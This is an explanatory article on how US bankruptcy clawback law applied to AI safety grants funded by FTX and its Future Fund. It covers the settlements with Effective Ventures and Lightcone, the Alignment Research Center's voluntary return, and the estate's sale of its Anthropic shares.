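Easton did not give the year of the second payment. But he included both donations in a chart of how the group had used the money missing on 30 June 2022, so the wires cannot date from October 2022. If they were sent in October 2021, as seems likely, they went out on the same day that Alameda's investment contract with Anthropic was signed. This does not show that anyone planned the two together.

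Easton's "must have" was stronger than his conclusion about a $1 million political donation by Nishad Singh. He said only that the donation "may have" come from customers, because he found about $1.5 billion from customers and $500 million from other sources near the payment. For the FTX Foundation, he reported no source other than customers. However, he described only the deposits from the day before, so the accounts may already have held other money.

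Easton's evidence therefore ties the foundation firmly to customers' deposits, but it does not show that those deposits funded any particular AI safety grant. He traced the $20 million only as far as the foundation, which probably received it months before the Future Fund opened. He did not follow the money to the Alignment Research Center, Cornell or any other recipient. Even if the foundation had kept all $20 million for the Future Fund, that would have covered only about 15% of the grants and investments the fund reported by June 2022.

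The case that the remaining grants also came at customers' expense rests on the finances of the companies that paid for them. By 30 June 2022, when the Future Fund had already committed $132 million, about $9 billion of customers' money was missing. The two donations that Easton traced equalled less than half a percent of that. Bankman-Fried's companies also had trading income and money from investors, so a particular researcher's grant could have come from a legitimate source. But companies that had spent so much of their customers' money could not afford to give away tens of millions of dollars, whichever account the grants came from.

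## When can a bankrupt donor's grants be taken back?

A bankruptcy estate in the United States can often take back a gift that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, and sometimes an older one, even if the recipient acted honestly. The money could have gone to the company's creditors, and a recipient who gave nothing in return has little basis for keeping it. Many researchers with FTX grants were in this position, but Anthropic had given shares in exchange for its $500 million.

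The main rules are in the Bankruptcy Code (title 11 of the US Code). They give an estate several ways to reverse a payment, each covering a set period before the petition date, which for most FTX companies was 11 November 2022.

| Type of claim | What the estate must show | How far back it reaches | Earliest date for FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (section 547) | An insolvent company paid an existing debt and favoured one creditor | 90 days, or one year for insiders | 13 August 2022, or 11 November 2021 for insiders |
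| Fraudulent transfer with actual intent (section 548) | The company meant to hinder, delay or defraud creditors | Two years | 11 November 2020 |
| Fraudulent transfer without fair return (section 548) | The company received too little and was insolvent or in similar trouble | Two years | 11 November 2020 |
| State-law claim (section 544) | Usually much the same as under section 548 | Typically four or five years | November 2018 or November 2017 |

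The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

### Preferences

A preference is a payment that favours one creditor over the others shortly before bankruptcy. Suppose a company owes $100 to each of ten suppliers but has only $500. If it pays one supplier in full the week before it files for bankruptcy, the other nine share $400 and get about $44 each. If the estate reverses the payment, all ten get $50. The favoured supplier may have done nothing wrong. The purpose of reversing the payment is to treat creditors equally, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Avoidance Powers*, a manual for government lawyers.

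Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 547* (2024), a payment can be taken back only if it was for a debt that already existed, the company was insolvent when it paid, and the creditor received more than it would have in a liquidation. The law presumes the company was insolvent during the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. Payments made up to a year before the filing can be taken back if the creditor was an insider, meaning someone close to the company, such as a director.

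A simple gift is not a preference, because the company owed the recipient nothing before it paid. But a grant agreement can create a debt before the payment is made. Posner (1995) noted in *Scholes v. Lehmann*, an appeals court opinion about a fraudster's donations, that courts often enforce promises to give to charity. If a researcher signed a binding agreement in June 2022 and received the money in September, the estate could argue that the September payment settled a debt.

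The researcher might defend against a preference claim by arguing that the payment was in the ordinary course of both sides' affairs. This defence would have been uncertain, because a fund that was only a few months old would have had a short record of ordinary practice. In a business bankruptcy filed in late 2022, the estate could not reverse a preference worth less than $7,575. Some of the Future Fund's student grants would have fallen below that limit, but section 548 has no such minimum.

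### Fraudulent transfers

The rules on fraudulent transfers were the greater danger for grantees. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548*, an estate can establish a claim by proving either that the company made the payment with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors or that, whatever its intent, it received less than reasonably equivalent value while in serious financial trouble. Both tests concern the donor's conduct or finances, so the recipient's innocence does not stop the estate from establishing its claim.

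Bankman-Fried's conviction would help an estate prove intent, but it would not be enough to prove it for every grant, because the jury did not decide why his companies gave money to any particular researcher. The estate might argue that donations improved FTX's reputation and so brought in more deposits.

A court-appointed manager named Cook made a similar argument against the American Cancer Society, claiming that donations it received from a company called Giant had helped lure investors into a fraud. In 2012 the appeals court rejected her claim for lack of evidence, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The American Cancer Society v. Cook*. Law Journal Newsletters (2012) added that the court did not need to consider the charity's defences of value and good faith. FTX's estate had much better evidence, including weeks of trial testimony from Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues,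 but it would still have needed to connect the fraud to the grants.

The estate can avoid that difficulty by arguing its case without relying on intent, but it must then prove facts about the company's finances. It can show that the company was insolvent when it paid, that the payment made it insolvent, that it had unreasonably little capital for its business, or that it expected to take on debts it could not pay.

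For a grant made in early 2022, the researcher and the estate could have disputed whether the donor was insolvent. The researcher could cite Alameda's large surplus on paper, and the estate could reply that the surplus included cryptocurrencies Alameda could never have sold at the stated prices. The outcome might also depend on which company paid the grant, since the insolvency test applies to the company that made the transfer.

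Posner's opinion helps the estate here. He counted defrauded investors as creditors from the moment of the fraud, even though they did not yet know about it, and concluded that the fraudster's companies had been insolvent from the beginning. His case involved a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money, whereas FTX ran a real exchange with trading income. But his reasoning suggests that a court should count what FTX owed its customers even while their account balances looked normal.

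### Older payments and state law

An estate can challenge older payments by using a creditor's rights under state law. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 544* allows this if an actual unsecured creditor could have challenged the payment. An FTX customer with an unpaid balance might be such a creditor.

Emily Chan, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, wrote in 2012 that most states had a time limit of four or five years. The limit can be longer if a fraud stayed hidden, because the uniform law that many states adopted allows an extra year from its discovery. Judge Owens held that a four-year limit could stretch to at least seven years, according to a case note listed with the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Detroit Judge Criticizes the Second Circuit’s Tribune Decision on the Safe Harbor*.

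Some states have instead shortened the time limit for recovering gifts from charities. Minnesota cut its limit from six years to two for gifts to charitable and religious organisations in 2012, after the businessman Tom Petters ran a $3.65 billion Ponzi scheme. The change also applied to lawsuits already under way. Petters's bankruptcy trustee, the person in charge of recovering money for creditors, estimated that he could now recover only about half of the $445 million he was seeking.

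### Why good faith did not protect a grantee

Section 548 lets someone who took the money "for value and in good faith" keep it, but only up to the value they gave the debtor. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* gives the example of an honest buyer who pays $300,000 for a house worth $1 million. The estate can cancel the sale, but the buyer has a claim on the house for the $300,000. A researcher who received a $300,000 gift and gave nothing in return has no comparable claim.

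*Scholes v. Lehmann* shows how this works for charities. Between 1987 and 1989, Michael Douglas raised $30 million by promising investors returns of 10 to 20 percent a month from trading commodities. He used most of the money to pay those returns and gave some to five religious organisations, which spent it on missionary work, earthquake relief and other projects. A court-appointed manager sued to recover the gifts, and the trial judge ordered the organisations to pay $509,000.

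Posner upheld the charities' liability. He reasoned that a gift is, by definition, not a fair exchange. He compared the case to a thief who drops stolen money into a church's collection plate, where few people would object to the victim getting it back. The harder question was whether the church must repay money it had already spent in good faith. Posner accepted that the charities' arguments for leniency had some appeal, but he thought only legislators could create an exception.

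His decision applied Illinois law, not the Bankruptcy Code, but he noted that the newer Illinois statute used almost the same language as the Code. Courts still rely on his decision. A bankruptcy judge in Virginia quoted it in a 2023 ruling against a church, according to Go Syfert's *Scholes v. Lehmann*, a record of later citations.

The policy question is whether charities or creditors should bear the loss when both are innocent. Chan notes that a charity can research a donor's background but can rarely trace the source of each donation, and that it often spends the money quickly. Creditors can answer that they never chose to give to charity, and that some charities are richer than the fraud's victims. In FTX's case, the choice was between protecting researchers' salaries and repaying customers' savings. The Bankruptcy Code generally favours the customers, and courts have little freedom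 to decide otherwise.

### Could research count as value?

Section 548 defines value as property or the settling or securing of a debt, so a researcher would have difficulty arguing that a year of work on AI safety gave the donor value. A paper that anyone can read may help the public, but it gives the company nothing it can sell to pay creditors. In the 2023 Virginia case, the judge held that a donor's "positive, altruistic feelings" were not value either, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Arrowsmith v. First United Methodist Church Ctr., Ala*.

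The argument is stronger if the company bought something specific. If Alameda had paid a programmer $50,000 for ownership of software worth about that much, the payment would have been an ordinary purchase. Some prizes and consulting contracts could fall between a purchase and a gift. The outcome would depend on what the company received and how much that was worth, whatever the parties called the payment.

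A researcher with a signed grant agreement could also argue that the company was legally bound to pay. If it was, the payment settled a debt, which counts as value. But section 548 also lets the estate cancel obligations, so the estate could attack the promise itself as one the company made for too little in return. The researcher would be in a better position if the company was solvent when it signed and became insolvent only later. Even then, Posner's opinion is an obstacle, because he held that an enforceable promise to give does not turn the gift into an exchange. And if the company paid during the 90 days before bankruptcy, proving the debt might help the estate show that the payment was a preference.

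### The exception for charitable gifts

Three years after Posner's decision, the U.S. Congress passed the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998. It protects a gift to a qualifying charity from the argument that the donor received too little in return. To qualify, the gift must be no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross income for that year, or be consistent with the donor's usual giving.

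The Act did not help FTX's grantees much, because the donor must be "a natural person", not a company. Congress was mainly concerned with ordinary churchgoers who gave part of their income before going bankrupt. *A Trustee's Dilemma*, by Richard Arrowsmith, a trustee who sued churches, and his lawyer Brittany Falabella, reviews the history. Both had an interest in a narrow reading, but the law's wording is clear that the donor must be a human being. Section 544 repeats the exception for state-law claims, with the same limit.

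The exception also covers only gifts to organisations, so an individual researcher could not use it, and it does not apply if the estate proves actual intent to defraud. Bloomberg Law's *Campaign Vendors Are the Next Clawback Targets in FTX Bankruptcy* suggests that some charities that received FTX money through political campaigns might be able to use the exception. This is doubtful for money that came from a company, because neither a company nor a campaign is a natural person.

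If one of Bankman-Fried's companies gave him money and he then gave it to a charity, the estate could reverse the first transfer and pursue the charity as a later recipient. A Virginia bankruptcy court held in 2024 that the 1998 exception does not protect a charity in that position. That ruling matters here because some grantees may have thought of Bankman-Fried, a natural person, as their donor.

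### Money that passed through another organisation

The estate may be able to recover FTX Foundation grants from researchers even though the foundation did not itself file for bankruptcy. Once the estate has reversed a payment, section 550, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), lets it recover from the first recipient or from later ones, though it can recover the full amount only once. *New Appeals Court Ruling on the Scope of Subsequent Transferee Liability* (Lowenthal, 2020) gives the simple example of a recipient who passes cash to someone else, who can then be liable too.

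The largest recent test involving charities was the 2015 bankruptcy of Health Diagnostic Laboratory, a blood-testing company. It had paid a sales firm, BlueWave, under an illegal agreement, and the courts reversed more than $221 million of payments. BlueWave's owners had given some of the money to churches. According to Arrowsmith and Falabella, one church had received more than $1.35 million and another more than $375,000. The court refused to dismiss the claims against them, even though neither had dealt with the laboratory. A third church had to pay $569,435 after the 2023 ruling, according to Meaden & Moore's *Church ordered to return more than $500,000 in donations*.

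Later recipients have a stronger defence than first recipients if they gave something in return. They can keep the money if they took it for value, in good faith and without knowing that the estate could reverse the original payment. Section 548 counts only value given "to the debtor", but section 550 has no such words for later recipients. In the Virginia case, the judge considered what the church had given its own donor, which suggests that value given to an intermediary can count. A charity's employee could therefore keep a salary paid from a grant that the estate could reverse, because the charity received work in exchange. A researcher who gave the charity nothing in return for a grant would not have this defence.

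A court may also decide that an intermediary was a "mere conduit", which passed the money on without real control over it. The next recipient then counts as the first recipient. Organisations cannot assume they will qualify as conduits. One court held a lawyer's company liable for settlement money it had passed on to a debtor and his family, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 550*.

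### Money already spent

Posner rejected the religious organisations' argument that they could not return what they no longer had. He reasoned that if spending the money were a defence, recipients would spend it as quickly as possible. Section 550 likewise allows a court to order recipients to pay the money's value instead of returning the money itself. It gives honest recipients some credit for improving property, such as repairing a building, but this doesn't help a researcher who spent a grant on rent and computing.

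A recipient's lack of money can still affect what an estate does, because a trustee has to consider whether a lawsuit will recover more than it costs. A researcher with few savings may be able to negotiate a smaller payment. But Arrowsmith and Falabella stress that a trustee owes a duty to creditors and would find it hard to justify abandoning a large claim with few defences.

Grantees could also have argued that the estate had no right to recover stolen deposits, because it can recover only transfers of the debtor's own property and the deposits never belonged to FTX. This argument has a serious disadvantage, since customers might then claim the money directly. Posner also observed that a person who obtains money by fraud, unlike a thief, can usually pass ownership to someone else, which weakens the argument.

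### Why Anthropic could keep the $500 million

Alameda paid Anthropic far more than it gave any researcher, but it received shares in return. As Posner explained in *Scholes v. Lehmann*, a purchase at a fair price does not reduce what creditors can recover, because the buyer only replaces one asset with another of similar value. In a later case described by the American Bankruptcy Institute, the same appeals court refused to reverse a payment, even though it had helped a Ponzi scheme, because it had not shrunk the debtor's estate.

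To challenge the purchase without proving intent to defraud, FTX's estate would have had to show that the shares were worth substantially less than $500 million when Alameda bought them. Independent investors, including Jaan Tallinn, had bought shares in the same round, which is good evidence that the price was fair. If the estate had proved that Bankman-Fried made the purchase to defraud creditors, Anthropic could still have used good faith as a defense, since it had given full value for the money.

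The estate also had little reason to try to recover what Alameda had paid Anthropic for its shares. It could not expect to get that money back and keep the shares as well, and it later sold them for more than twice the purchase price. A researcher's grant left the estate with nothing to sell, so a claim against the researcher was the only way to recover any of the money. Customers separately argued that the Anthropic shares belonged to them, but Anthropic could keep the money whoever won that dispute.

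Anthropic might have had a further defence in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 546*, which protects many payments for securities if a financial institution made or received them. It blocks preference claims, state-law claims and claims that the debtor received too little in return, but not claims under section 548 that the debtor actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Courts disagree about how far this protection extends, so it is unclear whether it would have covered a private purchase of shares in a young company.

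### The deadline for suing

The periods in the table above determine which payments an estate can challenge. Section 546 sets a separate deadline for suing, usually two years after the bankruptcy begins. For most FTX companies, that deadline was 11 November 2024. An estate can miss the deadline even if the payment was well within the period that section 548 covers.

The deadline applies whether a court has appointed a trustee or the company's own managers are running the case, as Duhé (1998) held in *Compuadd Corp. v. Texas Instruments Inc*. Sending a demand letter does not extend the deadline. The two sides can extend it by signing a tolling agreement, and a court sometimes extends it if someone hid the payment. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 546* describes one case in which a court did so because a debtor failed to disclose a transfer. Section 550 allows up to one more year to collect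 after a court has reversed a payment, provided the bankruptcy case is still open.

### A $300,000 grant

Suppose Alameda paid $300,000 directly to an independent AI safety researcher in California on 11 March 2022, eight months before the petition date. The researcher had no other connection with FTX, suspected nothing and published all the work freely. By the time FTX failed, the researcher had spent $200,000 on living costs and computing and had $100,000 left.

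| Test | Result for this grant |
|---|---|
| Was it a preference? | No. It was outside the 90 days, and the researcher was not an insider. |
| Did Alameda intend to defraud creditors? | Possibly. The estate would need evidence about Alameda's reasons for paying. |
| Did Alameda receive reasonably equivalent value? | Almost certainly not. Alameda owned none of the research. |
| Was Alameda insolvent or in similar trouble? | Probably, if the court counted its debts to FTX and valued its assets cautiously. The researcher could dispute this. |
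| Does good faith help? | Very little, because the researcher gave Alameda no value. |
| Does the charitable exception apply? | No. The donor was a company and the recipient was an individual. |
| Does it matter that $200,000 is gone? | Not to the amount owed. The estate could claim all $300,000. |
| When did the estate have to sue? | By 11 November 2024, unless the two sides agreed to extend the time. |

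The researcher's best defence would be to make the estate prove Alameda's financial condition in March 2022. That would need expert evidence, which might cost both sides a large part of the $300,000. A settlement for the unspent $100,000 would be reasonable for both, although the law would not require the estate to accept it.

Now suppose Alameda had paid a university that employed the researcher. The university would be the first recipient, and the estate could claim the $300,000 from it. The charitable exception would still not apply because the donor was a company. The researcher could keep any salary because they had worked for it in good faith. If the university had instead awarded the money as a fellowship with no duties, the researcher would have given nothing in return and could be liable as a later recipient. The estate could pursue both the university and the researcher but could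 not collect more than $300,000 in total.

If Alameda had paid the researcher directly on 11 May 2020, 30 months before the petition date, section 548 would not apply. The estate would have to use state law, and a typical four-year limit would still have had 18 months left when FTX filed for bankruptcy. The estate would then have had two years to sue, as with its other claims. But it would have had to prove that Alameda was insolvent in May 2020 or that the payment was part of a fraud at that time, and evidence from 2022 would be much less useful. A two-year limit like Minnesota's would not help this researcher, because it protects only charitable and religious organisations.

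The estate could bring the same basic claim against a researcher living abroad, but would have more difficulty enforcing it. US courts have disagreed about when clawback powers apply to payments received in other countries. Even with a US judgment, the estate might need a foreign court's help to collect the money. It could also try to sue under the other country's law, where the deadline might be later than November 2024 and the defences more generous. The cost of lawyers in two countries might deter the estate from suing over $300,000.

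## What happened to the researchers who had been paid?

The FTX estate mainly sought to recover money from organisations that had received millions of dollars. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities at the centre of effective altruism, gave back everything it had received in 2022, about $26.8 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, settled a lawsuit for $1.7 million. Researchers with small grants seem to have kept what they had received, though some never got money the Future Fund had promised them.

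### The first months

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that their open letter became public through a journalist's Twitter account. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded the grants. They thought the fund would probably not honour many of its commitments. They gave grantees an email address for questions, which they offered to answer only in a personal capacity.

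Grantees still waiting for money were affected first. A doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge told Reuters he had to drop out, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* (2023). Another grantee had left a job and moved abroad, assuming FTX's money would continue, and then had to pay to move back.

Grantees who already had their money soon heard that the responsible thing to do was stop spending it. The advice was sensible because the estate could reclaim even money they had spent, but it was harder for organisations with staff, rent and signed contracts to stop quickly. It was easier for one freelance researcher, who had savings and other clients. The researcher had received $33,000 that summer and stopped work on the project with about a fifth of it left.

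In early February 2023, the estate asked people who had received payments from FTX to return them by the end of the month. The estate did not mention the Future Fund in its request, and The Deep Dive reported that none of the fund's beneficiaries had yet received a formal demand letter. Grantees knew the estate could pursue them, but they did not know if it would.

The table shows what became of the four largest documented cases connected with AI safety.

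| Recipient | Received from FTX | What happened | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Offered to return the money in 2022 | All of it, less expenses |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | The estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 | Unknown |
| Effective Ventures (US and UK) | $26.8 million in 2022 | Settled in late 2023 | $26.8 million |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | The estate sued in May 2024, then settled | $1.7 million |

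### The Alignment Research Center's voluntary return

Before the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center announced that its $1.25 million grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside until it could find a responsible way to return it, but kept the option of changing its mind, for instance if customers unexpectedly got all their money back. In 2024 it reported that it had returned the grant to the FTX estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

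The centre called this a particularly easy decision because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy lists a general support grant to the centre of exactly $1.25 million in November 2022, which looks like a replacement. The centre thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would never have started without FTX.

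Returning money voluntarily could take a long time, because a donor's bankruptcy makes it unclear who should receive it. ProPublica (2022), a nonprofit news organisation, promised in December 2022 to return $1.6 million that the Bankman-Fried family's foundation had given it for pandemic reporting. It reached an agreement with the estate eleven months later. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University also decided to return its FTX gifts, about $5.5 million that had mostly supported pandemic research.

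### The Center for AI Safety and the subpoena

The Center for AI Safety did not cooperate as readily. On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena covering the centre's records of the payments and, as Bloomberg Law reported, any contracts, which could have helped the estate judge whether FTX had received anything in return.

The estate's lawyers wrote that the centre had "rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting", according to PYMNTS. The two sides had spoken by phone on 22 August and exchanged emails in early October but did not agree. This is the estate's version of events, and a grantee can have ordinary legal reasons for refusing to give records to someone who may sue it.

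The motion requested information but did not accuse the centre of wrongdoing or demand the $6.5 million. It does not show whether the centre later repaid any of the money.

### Effective Ventures repays everything from 2022

Effective Ventures consisted of a British charity and an American one. They provided a legal home for projects including the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

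In November 2023 the estate asked the court to approve a settlement of more than $22.5 million with the American charity (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The following month, Effective Ventures announced that both charities had settled and had paid a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to a report by its regulator, the Charity Commission. The American charity therefore paid the remaining $22.54 million, which matches the court motion.

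Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, started an online discussion of the motion's terms. The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and the estate gave up its claim to that money. One participant thought the charity had much better defences for the older payments. Those from 2018 were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it would have been harder to prove that Alameda was insolvent in 2018. The same participant thought the charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for the money it received in 2022.

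Most of the American charity's 2022 money was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. About $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund, another source of AI safety grants. The Future Fund had listed about $29 million in grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, more than Effective Ventures received from FTX in all of 2022. The Future Fund either never paid part of that sum or paid some of it by another route.

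Effective Ventures assured its supporters that new donations would not pay for the settlement, because all the money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew about and supported this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost, but Effective Ventures did not name the donors. To the extent that donors other than FTX paid, they bore the cost of work that FTX had originally funded.

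Effective Ventures had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The charity did not publish the details, saying that this could reveal confidences and give up legal protections, so the public has only the charity's own account of the investigation it commissioned. The finding also does not rule out that people there missed or ignored warning signs.

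In the same announcement, Effective Ventures said it would turn its projects into independent organisations over the next year or two. FTX's collapse had made it much more obvious that keeping so many projects inside the same charities was risky.

### Lightcone goes to court

Lightcone received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed, according to Habryka. The money had paid for shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related website for technical research.

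The estate wrote to Lightcone in 2023, and Habryka left at least some of the letters unanswered. He said he had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and practically every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait. They warned that the estate might not yet be able to settle and would use anything he told it against him. He later came to think following this advice was a mistake. The Center for AI Safety may have received similar advice.

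Habryka also tried to raise money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts. Lightcone had roughly $900,000. It then offered the estate about $700,000, or 17.5 cents for each dollar of grants. Habryka says the estate rejected this without making a counter-offer.

On 13 May 2024 the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that gave Lightcone its legal status and handled its money. It was the first defendant in the case, which also named two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation. The court docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) classifies the case as a fraudulent transfer claim. The complaint listed transfers from 3 March to 3 October 2022. All of them were well within the two-year period, and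 the last three were within 90 days of the bankruptcy.

Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports that the estate demanded about $5 million, which it said had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley, California. Lightcone now runs it as a conference venue called Lighthaven. Habryka disputed the figure because it included a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid towards the purchase and that Lightcone had never owned. A title company was holding the deposit and was due to return it to FTX in early November 2022, but FTX was collapsing and the company could not reach anyone there. Habryka also denied that the grants had paid for the hotel.

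The parties settled later in 2024 for $1.7 million. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal from the end of that year, Habryka describes this as around half of what FTX had given. It is about 43% of the $4 million he had mentioned earlier. Legal fees came to another 15% of the grants, or roughly $600,000. Before paying its own lawyers, the estate got about $1 million more than Lightcone had first offered.

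Lightcone did not have $1.7 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, provided it as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of any later grants recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, so Lightcone was in effect paying much of the settlement out of money for its future work.

Effective Ventures repaid all the money it received from FTX in 2022 and Lightcone repaid less than half, although the law gave neither much protection. The main reason for the difference seems to be that Effective Ventures had donors ready to pay the full amount, while the FTX estate could have won the full $4 million from Lightcone in court and then struggled to collect it.

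### Why small grants were left alone

When the estate asked the court to approve the American settlement with Effective Ventures, it said that suing the many smaller recipients who had received FTX's money through the charity would have been uneconomical, according to participants in Habryka's discussion. The estate's lawyers added that these recipients might have had further defences. That may have been a standard argument for approving a settlement, but it is consistent with the law's greater protection for people who receive money indirectly and give something in return.

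Suing people the Future Fund had paid directly also made little financial sense, since a contested lawsuit could have cost much of a typical grant. The freelance researcher with the $33,000 grants received one email claiming to be from the estate, suspected a scam and ignored it, and nobody followed up.

The estate filed about 25 lawsuits just before the deadline in November 2024, according to The Block's *FTX sues exploiter who filed bankruptcy claim, Scaramucci, Storybook Brawl developers* (2024). The defendants included the financier Anthony Scaramucci, the makers of a video game, the head of a bank that FTX had invested heavily in, and a trader accused of taking hundreds of millions of dollars from the exchange. The estate could recover much more money from these claims than from a student's summer grant.

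The estate never published a rule for choosing its targets. Its behaviour suggests that it wrote to organisations with large grants, accepted voluntary returns, and sued when negotiations failed and the sum was worth the cost. The smallest sum it would have sued for is less clear. The Alignment Research Center returned its $1.25 million without a demand from the estate, so that case does not show whether the estate would have sued for that amount.

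### After the deadline

The two-year deadline for suing passed in November 2024, and the estate does not appear to have obtained a general extension. This removed almost all the legal risk for American grantees whom the estate had not sued and who had not signed a tolling agreement. Such agreements are usually private, so outsiders cannot tell how many grantees signed one.

Recipients abroad had less certainty. One grantee in New Zealand did not expect to feel completely safe until that country's six-year limit had passed, but doubted that the estate would hire lawyers there over a fairly small grant.

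Litigation against much larger recipients continued. The trust that now collects money for FTX's creditors sued Genesis Digital Assets, the cryptocurrency miner in Easton's analysis, for $1.15 billion, nearly 300 times the size of Lightcone's grants. It dropped the case permanently in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026).

### Should grantees return money they could legally keep?

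After the deadline, the freelance researcher still had more than $6,000. Friends in the same position were keeping their money, but the researcher could not think of a justification for keeping it that would satisfy a stranger. The estate did not answer months of emails offering to return the money, so the researcher planned to give it to Feeding America, a hunger charity, partly because FTX had never shown much interest in poverty in the United States. Another recipient had already given an entire grant to charities working in poor countries.

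The simplest argument for returning the money is that it was stolen. During the debate, one critic compared grantees to a person who receives somebody else's car and then looks for excuses to keep it. Receiving the car innocently is no reason to keep it once the owner appears. The comparison works well for unspent money, because a grantee who returns it is no worse off than before the grant. It works less well for a grantee who gave up other paid work to do the project and has already spent the salary on rent.

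Another argument depends on why the money was stolen. Most thieves want the money for themselves, so taking it back defeats their purpose. But if Bankman-Fried and his colleagues stole partly to fund causes they believed in, the theft succeeded to the extent that those causes kept the money. This was the freelance researcher's main reason for refusing to use the remainder on a new project, and also why the researcher looked for a charity outside FTX's interests. The researcher did not think people should repay wages they had earned or costs they had taken on in good faith.

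Individuals may have a stronger case than charities for not repaying money they have already spent. A researcher who works on a grant for a year gives up what they could have earned elsewhere that year. A charity exists to spend money on its cause, so if it receives $500,000 for research and spends it on research, it has achieved its aim. Repaying the money may leave it with less for future research, but the earlier work still exists.

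One objection to repayment is that it moves the loss onto people who had nothing to do with FTX, such as Lightcone's later donors, whose money went to a settlement over work from 2022 instead of to new work. But FTX's customers had nothing to do with Lightcone either and, as a participant in the discussion with Habryka put it, the charity at least got some value from the money, while the victims got none. This is a good reason for a charity to repay a substantial part of a spent grant if it can do so without closing, but a weaker reason for a researcher with no savings to go into debt.

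Habryka thought bankruptcy law was "kind of broken" in how it treats nonprofits. He suggested extending the 1998 exception for charitable gifts, which covers only individual donors, to companies and foundations. The other participant objected that managers who saw their company failing could then give away its creditors' money. An insolvent company should also have stricter duties to its creditors than an insolvent person who gives to a church. The objection is persuasive in FTX's case, because the Future Fund was making grants when billions of dollars of customers' money were already missing.

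Some grantees had doubts about Bankman-Fried before they took his money. In the discussion below Beckstead and colleagues' letter, someone answering for Lightcone wrote that they had warned colleagues about his reputation for dishonesty. Lightcone took the grants anyway. The writer thought it acceptable to take openly given money from people with bad values, since this left more of the better donors' money for other projects. Nobody the writer had spoken to had expected large-scale fraud. Such doubts make it harder to argue that a grantee could not have seen any risk in the money, though doubting a donor's honesty is far from knowing about a theft.

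### Did repaying the customers change the argument?

By early 2024 the estate expected to repay customers in full, based on what their accounts were worth when FTX filed for bankruptcy. Some bankruptcy lawyers thought this would weaken clawback claims that did not involve fraud, because creditors would no longer need the money. The estate still sued Lightcone that May.

Whether customers were repaid "in full" depended on what they had owned. Someone with $1,000 in cash could recover all of it, plus something extra for the delay. Someone with $1,000 of bitcoin received a similar payment, but by 2025 the same coins would have been worth around $6,000. Customers who had deposited bitcoin therefore disputed the claim of a 100% recovery, according to Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024). The estate answered that it could not return coins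 it did not have. When FTX.com filed for bankruptcy, it held only 0.1% of the bitcoin its customers thought they had there, and one of the estate's advisers testified that buying the missing cryptocurrency would be far too expensive.

This weakens one argument for returning grants, that customers urgently needed the money to recover their deposits. It does not remove the argument, because many customers still ended up with much less than if they had kept their coins. But a grantee who sent money to the estate could not direct it to those customers, because the bankruptcy plan determined who was paid and how much. Giving the money to another charity would not help them.

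The customers' repayment hardly changes the argument about incentives. Customers recovered their dollars because the estate spent two years selling assets and pursuing claims, and Bankman-Fried's companies had still taken the deposits without permission. A grantee with unspent money had done nothing more to earn it by the time customers were repaid.

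## How was the Anthropic stake sold, and was it sold too early?

The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in the spring of 2024 for about $1.34 billion, roughly 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. If it had kept them, they would have been worth about $43.3 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026. Bankman-Fried blames the estate's managers for missing this gain, but they had creditors to pay, and in 2024 nobody could have counted on Anthropic growing so much.

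### The first attempt and the 2024 motion

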